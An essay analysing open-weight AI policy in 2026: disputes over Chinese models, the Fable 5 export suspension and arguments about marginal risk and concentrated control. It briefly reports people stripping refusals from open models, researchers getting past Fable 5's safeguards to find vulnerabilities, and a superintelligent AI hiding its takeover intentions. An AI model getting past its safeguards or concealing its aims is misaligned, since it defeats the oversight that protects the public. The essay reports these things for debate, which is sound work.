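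Officials worried about hacking and dependence on China. They also objected to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies could face sanctions if they had stolen intellectual property this way. This objection is the closest thing in the dispute to the copyright argument Stokes expected, except that American AI companies, rather than artists, were complaining that someone had trained a model on their work without permission.

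The industry answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It concedes that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that open models increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider, and asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions". In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison read it as an attempt to prevent an American ban.

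None of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, but Google and OpenAI joined within three days. Amazon and Cloudflare also signed, and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270 names. By signing, the owners of three of the four platforms that Stokes expected to ban model files publicly opposed restricting them. Apple didn't sign, but since 2023 its App Store has carried apps that run open models on an iPhone.

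Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, like Microsoft, sell the computing power that customers use to run open models, so they have a motive to support those models. Stokes overlooked this when he cast the platforms as censors. Signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't oblige any of them to host a particular model, but a company secretly hostile to open models could have stayed silent, as Apple did.

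Anthropic, which sells closed models, was the most prominent company to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). After critics accused it of trying to protect its business, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals and would shelter American AI companies from competition. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

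Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds the statement ambiguous. Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. If such models failed a mandatory test, the testing requirement could keep them off the market much as a ban would. Whether that would be good depends on how dangerous the models are.

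### What the government has restricted so far

By late November 2026, US officials had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. They were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites when they use Chinese models. The rule would affect Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The government had also used an Alibaba model on a federal website to help people search proposed regulations.

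The White House has so far been lenient towards American open models. In August, it gave AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and left out American open-weight ones, though officials could add the open-weight models later if their abilities jumped.

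Members of Congress want to go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a clause in the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies. A separate House bill would cover the whole federal government and any software built on a banned model. Neither bill was law in mid-October. They would not ban Chinese models from ordinary commerce, but Zhou thinks they may still lead companies that serve federal agencies or work in regulated industries to rely less on these models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a November report by two House committees that also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

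The Senate clause also covers "derivative models", meaning models made from a banned one by fine-tuning, merging, distillation or rounding the weights. Its drafters needed the term because a ban on one exact file is almost useless. On the podcast AI Security Ops, the security researcher Brian Fehrman points out that changing the last decimal place of some weights makes a different file that behaves almost identically but no longer matches a fingerprint of the original. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise warns that people can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products. That would also make the ban Stokes describes hard to enforce.

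Ethan Robish, another speaker on the podcast, suggests the government could get around this by letting people keep the weights but forbidding companies to run the model for anyone else. That would have had little effect on the small LLaMA models of 2023, which ran on laptops, but it would greatly affect a model like Kimi, which takes up more than a terabyte and which almost everyone uses through someone else's servers. For the largest models, then, the government could still apply pressure effectively through AWS, but the app stores would hardly matter.

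Closed models turned out to be easy to suppress. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Stokes had expected closed models to survive a crackdown because their owners could control them, but that control meant a government order could cut off every user at once. This is a better argument for downloadable models than several of Stokes's own, because the order couldn't have removed files from people's own computers.

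### Are model files contraband yet?

Stokes's forecast has about fourteen months left to run, but the half about open models becoming contraband looks wrong. Chinese models alone make up 41% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), and in October they took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter. The platforms have not acted together against model files, and none of his four justifications has led to a general ban.

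A disaster could still change this. Astral Codex Ten expects criminals to use open models for large-scale hacking, and the government to ban the models once the damage runs into billions of dollars. Stokes would then be right that open models would be suppressed, but the government would have done it, probably through a new law.

Open models could also become scarce without a ban if their developers stop publishing their best weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

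## How does he answer the objection that open models are dangerous?

Stokes answers this objection only in part. He has argued that a pause on the most advanced AI research makes no sense, that the first rules on AI will be bad, and that nobody knows whether machines with general intelligence are possible. Critics of open release mostly make the narrower complaint that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, stop people changing them or see what people do with them. Stokes's Blaze Media article, which covers four rationales for a ban, doesn't mention recall, hacking or biological weapons.

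### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to take a public and verifiable pause of at least six months from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Stokes replied on 30 March with a newsletter post, *AI Safety: A Technical & Ethnographic Overview*. Upcarta's *AI Safety* (2023) preserves his introduction, in which he calls the post the "spiciest" thing he has published in the newsletter.

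Stokes gives the core of his reply in a thread about the post, which Upcarta reproduces. He compares the research the signatories wanted to stop to "gain of function" work in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them. He thinks nobody can separate this research from the rest of the field: "You either pause all AI development, or gain-of-function proceeds." He therefore calls the main request "fundamentally nonsensical".

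That claim is too strong. A day later, the organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they wanted to pause only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other research and products already on the market could continue. A lab can follow such a rule because a record-breaking training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and nobody starts one by accident. Anthropic evidently also thinks the most advanced work can be singled out. In 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

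Stokes has a better point if he means that models could still improve during such a pause. Larger training runs aren't the only source of new abilities, which also come from better training methods, fine-tuning and software that lets models use tools. Stanford's Alpaca team made LLaMA much more useful without a giant training run, and some models now beat the leading models of 2023 despite being far smaller. A limit on the largest runs would have delayed the strongest models while everyone else caught up. The signatories could accept that and still want a six-month pause.

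The argument has little to do with openness, because the pause would have applied to every lab, whether or not it planned to publish its weights. Someone could agree with Stokes about the letter and still want all labs to keep their weights private.

Stokes didn't dismiss the whole subject, since in the thread he places himself in the middle category of AI "safetyists". He also predicted that society was "going full Butlerian", and "probably sooner rather than later", but this hasn't happened yet. The phrase refers to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

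### Rules he expects and general intelligence he doubts

By June 2023, Stokes was treating regulation as a certainty. He opens his next post on the subject, which appears in RealClearBooks' *How To Regulate AI, If You Must*, by reasoning that people will make rules about AI because it is so powerful, and that the rules will be bad because it is so new. He expects the first attempts to amount to "fighting the last war" and to be a net loss for humanity. But he also sees a rare opportunity for people who build AI or write about it to set the terms of a debate that will last for generations.

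This is more constructive than his Blaze Media article, where he presents the campaign against model files as a threat to fight. He still says he is mostly "not a fan" of the people making the rules. In his opening, he names no rule he would accept, so a lawmaker gets no guidance on how to handle a downloadable model that is good at hacking. Eight days later, he published a guest post on AI risks short of human extinction, but it gives another writer's answer.

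Stokes returned to the larger fears in 2025. In July, he and Julie Fredrickson published *Be Not Afraid*, a talk they had given at a gathering in Wyoming. On 15 September, he published *Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means one that far surpasses them. In lines quoted by Reletter's *jonstokes.com*, he says he always tells people he is "extremely skeptical" that either is close, though he admits there is something tribal about that answer. In the subtitle, he says he doesn't know whether AGI is possible or when it might come, "and neither does anyone else".

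His scepticism about the near term has held up poorly. Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. But the research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. It is still reasonable to be unsure when AGI will arrive, but it is much harder to be confident that it is far away.

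Most of Stokes's case for openness doesn't depend on his agnosticism about AGI. People can want to make films on a laptop, or ask questions without going through Google, whatever they think of AGI. His lack of worry about the dangers depends on it more. But a model without general intelligence could still do serious damage if it were very good at one dangerous thing, such as breaking into computers, and being agnostic about AGI doesn't answer that concern.

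### What a developer can't take back

Critics argued against open release as soon as LLaMA leaked in March 2023. In a tweet quoted by gHacks' *Brace for impact*, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". That June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law complained to Meta that anyone in the world could get the model "without monitoring or oversight". They also acknowledged that open-source software can be an extraordinary resource, and that many experts think open access helps people develop safeguards.

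A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once or switch the model off. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one, and those who want to exploit the flaw are the most likely to do so.

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that people can also permanently remove the refusals a developer trained into an open-weight model, and that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

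The developers of downloaded models don't know how people use them, because the models can run without an internet connection. The evidence of misuse is therefore mostly anecdotal. An NPR report carried by WYSU describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, worries less about the information than about the encouragement an isolated person with a violent plan may get from an enthusiastic AI companion.

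Closed models don't prevent all of this. Users have got around ordinary chatbots' refusals, and people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. But a company can look for such behaviour and close an account. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch people who get around its safeguards. That helps safety but reduces privacy, which is one of the main attractions of running a model at home.

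Developers can reduce some of the danger before they publish a model. Early research suggests that removing material on biological weapons from the training data makes a model less likely to give harmful answers on the subject. Developers can also test a model for dangerous abilities and withhold it if it has them. Stokes could endorse these measures without giving up much of his case for openness. They work less well for hacking, because much of what makes a model good at finding flaws in code also makes it good at writing and repairing code.

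### How much harm does a release add?

Defenders of open models often reply that what matters is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, an article in The Verge, included both Ladish's warning and an early version of this reply. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but "there don't seem to be any documented cases." They didn't count cheating students or AI-written spam sites because the people responsible didn't intend to cause harm.

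That was a fair answer to alarm about LLaMA, which was hard to set up and weak by today's standards. It is less convincing now that models are much more capable. It also has a permanent weakness, because if nobody can see how people use downloaded models, a shortage of documented cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed service.

An experiment avoids this problem by directly measuring what people can do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that a chatbot of that period couldn't easily turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, since much of the skill is manual.

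The trial gives only limited support for open release. It used models from mid-2025, and the open models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. With 153 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect, which would matter if millions of people had access. The participants were novices, so the results are weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might benefit more from advice. The results also offer little reassurance about hacking, which doesn't require a laboratory.

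The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 produced some evidence on hacking. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but comparing models in this way is a sensible measure of marginal risk, and it suggests that the bypass added almost none.

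But each release raises the baseline against which the next one's marginal risk is measured. If one company publishes a model that is slightly better at hacking than anything available, the added risk is small, and a competitor can then make the same argument for a slightly better model. After ten such releases, the total added risk may be large, even though each one added little. The argument works best for a model that is clearly less capable than those everyone can already use.

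Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that open models will probably cause serious harm but still declines to campaign against them. He reasons that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one, so safety campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would give no warning. Hacking with open models would give plenty of warning, in his view, but a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it could win.

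He thinks bioterrorism would probably also give some warning before a catastrophe. The median death toll of the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI should double an attacker's effectiveness before multiplying it by a thousand. He therefore expects a failed or minor attack to come first and frighten governments into acting. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

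The bigger problem with Alexander's plan is that a ban would come too late to contain the model that caused the harm. The government could stop new releases and make the file harder to find, but criminals would keep their copies. This matters more for models that fit on a laptop, the kind Stokes most wants people to have, than for the largest models, which hardly anyone can run at home.

Alexander does offer some reassurance about the models themselves. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with the algorithm could build AI as advanced as the developer's. Training has turned out to need so much computing power that people with a model's weights can use it, and retrain it for crime, but can't develop it into the next leading model. Closed models are also about six months ahead of the best open ones, so their developers should notice a dangerous ability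 before open models have it and have some time to warn people.

### Concentrated control as a danger

Stokes presents control by a few companies mostly as a threat to competition and creative freedom. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, turned the same worry into an argument about safety. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

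Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always do harm in the wrong hands. A developer can therefore promise safety only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a restricted service. The people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, that gives them an enormous advantage, and everyone who wants power will try to get the same access. Some will bribe or blackmail an employee for the weights. Others will spend about $100 million, Howard's rough figure at the time, to train their own. The restrictions would then keep the best models from ordinary people but not from governments, large companies and organised crime.

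Howard also thinks the restrictions would be very hard to enforce. Gaming computers contain the same kind of chip that developers use to train models, and volunteers could link many of them over the internet. To prevent this, a government would have to watch what people do on their own machines. This is close to the argument missing from Stokes's thread on the pause letter, that if dangerous research can't be separated from harmless research, a serious attempt to stop it requires surveillance of everyone.

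Howard proposes regulating how people use models instead of how developers make them. People who cause harm with AI would be liable for it, companies would disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect the places where an attack could do the most damage, such as laboratories. This programme is much fuller than anything in the opening of Stokes's post on regulation.

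Liability works well against a hospital that uses a bad diagnostic tool, but poorly against a hacker in another country and hardly at all against someone willing to die. Howard replies that most people are good and will use the same models to defend everyone else. This may be right for software, particularly if defenders get the strongest models first and can repair flaws before attackers find them. But the need for that head start is an argument for delaying open release. With a new disease, one attacker could do more harm in a week than thousands of well-meaning people could repair in a year.

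Howard also writes "We have time" and cites an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is below 1%. That estimate looks much too confident now. His central argument still holds without it, because the danger of concentrated control increases as AI becomes more powerful, but so does the danger of misuse.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

A US government export order tested this argument in practice in June 2026, when it led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order arrived on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released them. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger,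 and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

The government let a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

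The episode strongly supports the fear of concentrated control. Officials took only hours to cut off a product used worldwide, on thin evidence and without a public hearing. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be a Mistake*, an op-ed written within about a week of the order, Xu and a co-author feared the order might be the "opening salvo" of more regulation. The episode also fits Stokes's prediction about rules suited to earlier problems, since officials applied export controls designed for goods and technical secrets crossing borders to an online service.

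This danger differed somewhat from the ones Stokes and Howard had described. Howard feared that companies with the best models could become more powerful than any state, and Stokes expected Big Tech to be in control. In this case, one of the world's most valuable AI companies obeyed the government the same evening. The harm was also limited, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and customers could turn to its competitors. Stokes has spent "many hundreds of dollars" on Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming tool. Its users lost the newest model for nearly three weeks but could keep using an older one.

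Companies exercise their own control more quietly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic downgrades some requests to Fable 5, partly because its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. It also cites national security, since it doesn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. The ban on building competitors protects Anthropic's business, and customers can't overrule the downgrade. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't face this interference.

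The same episode shows a drawback of open release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, repair its safeguards and release it again. If the Amazon researchers had found something really dangerous, the government's power to stop the model would have been extremely valuable. Officials would have had no such power over an open-weight model, which would have prevented this mistake but also left them unable to stop a real emergency. Which matters more depends on how dangerous the model is, and Stokes doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be before he would want its developer to keep the weights private.

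There may be other ways to limit abuse of power. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Astral Codex Ten argues that people could remain "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs" without open weights, though the routes are fewer and harder. For now, Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. That may well make the models safer, but it also gives officials and a few large companies access before anyone else.
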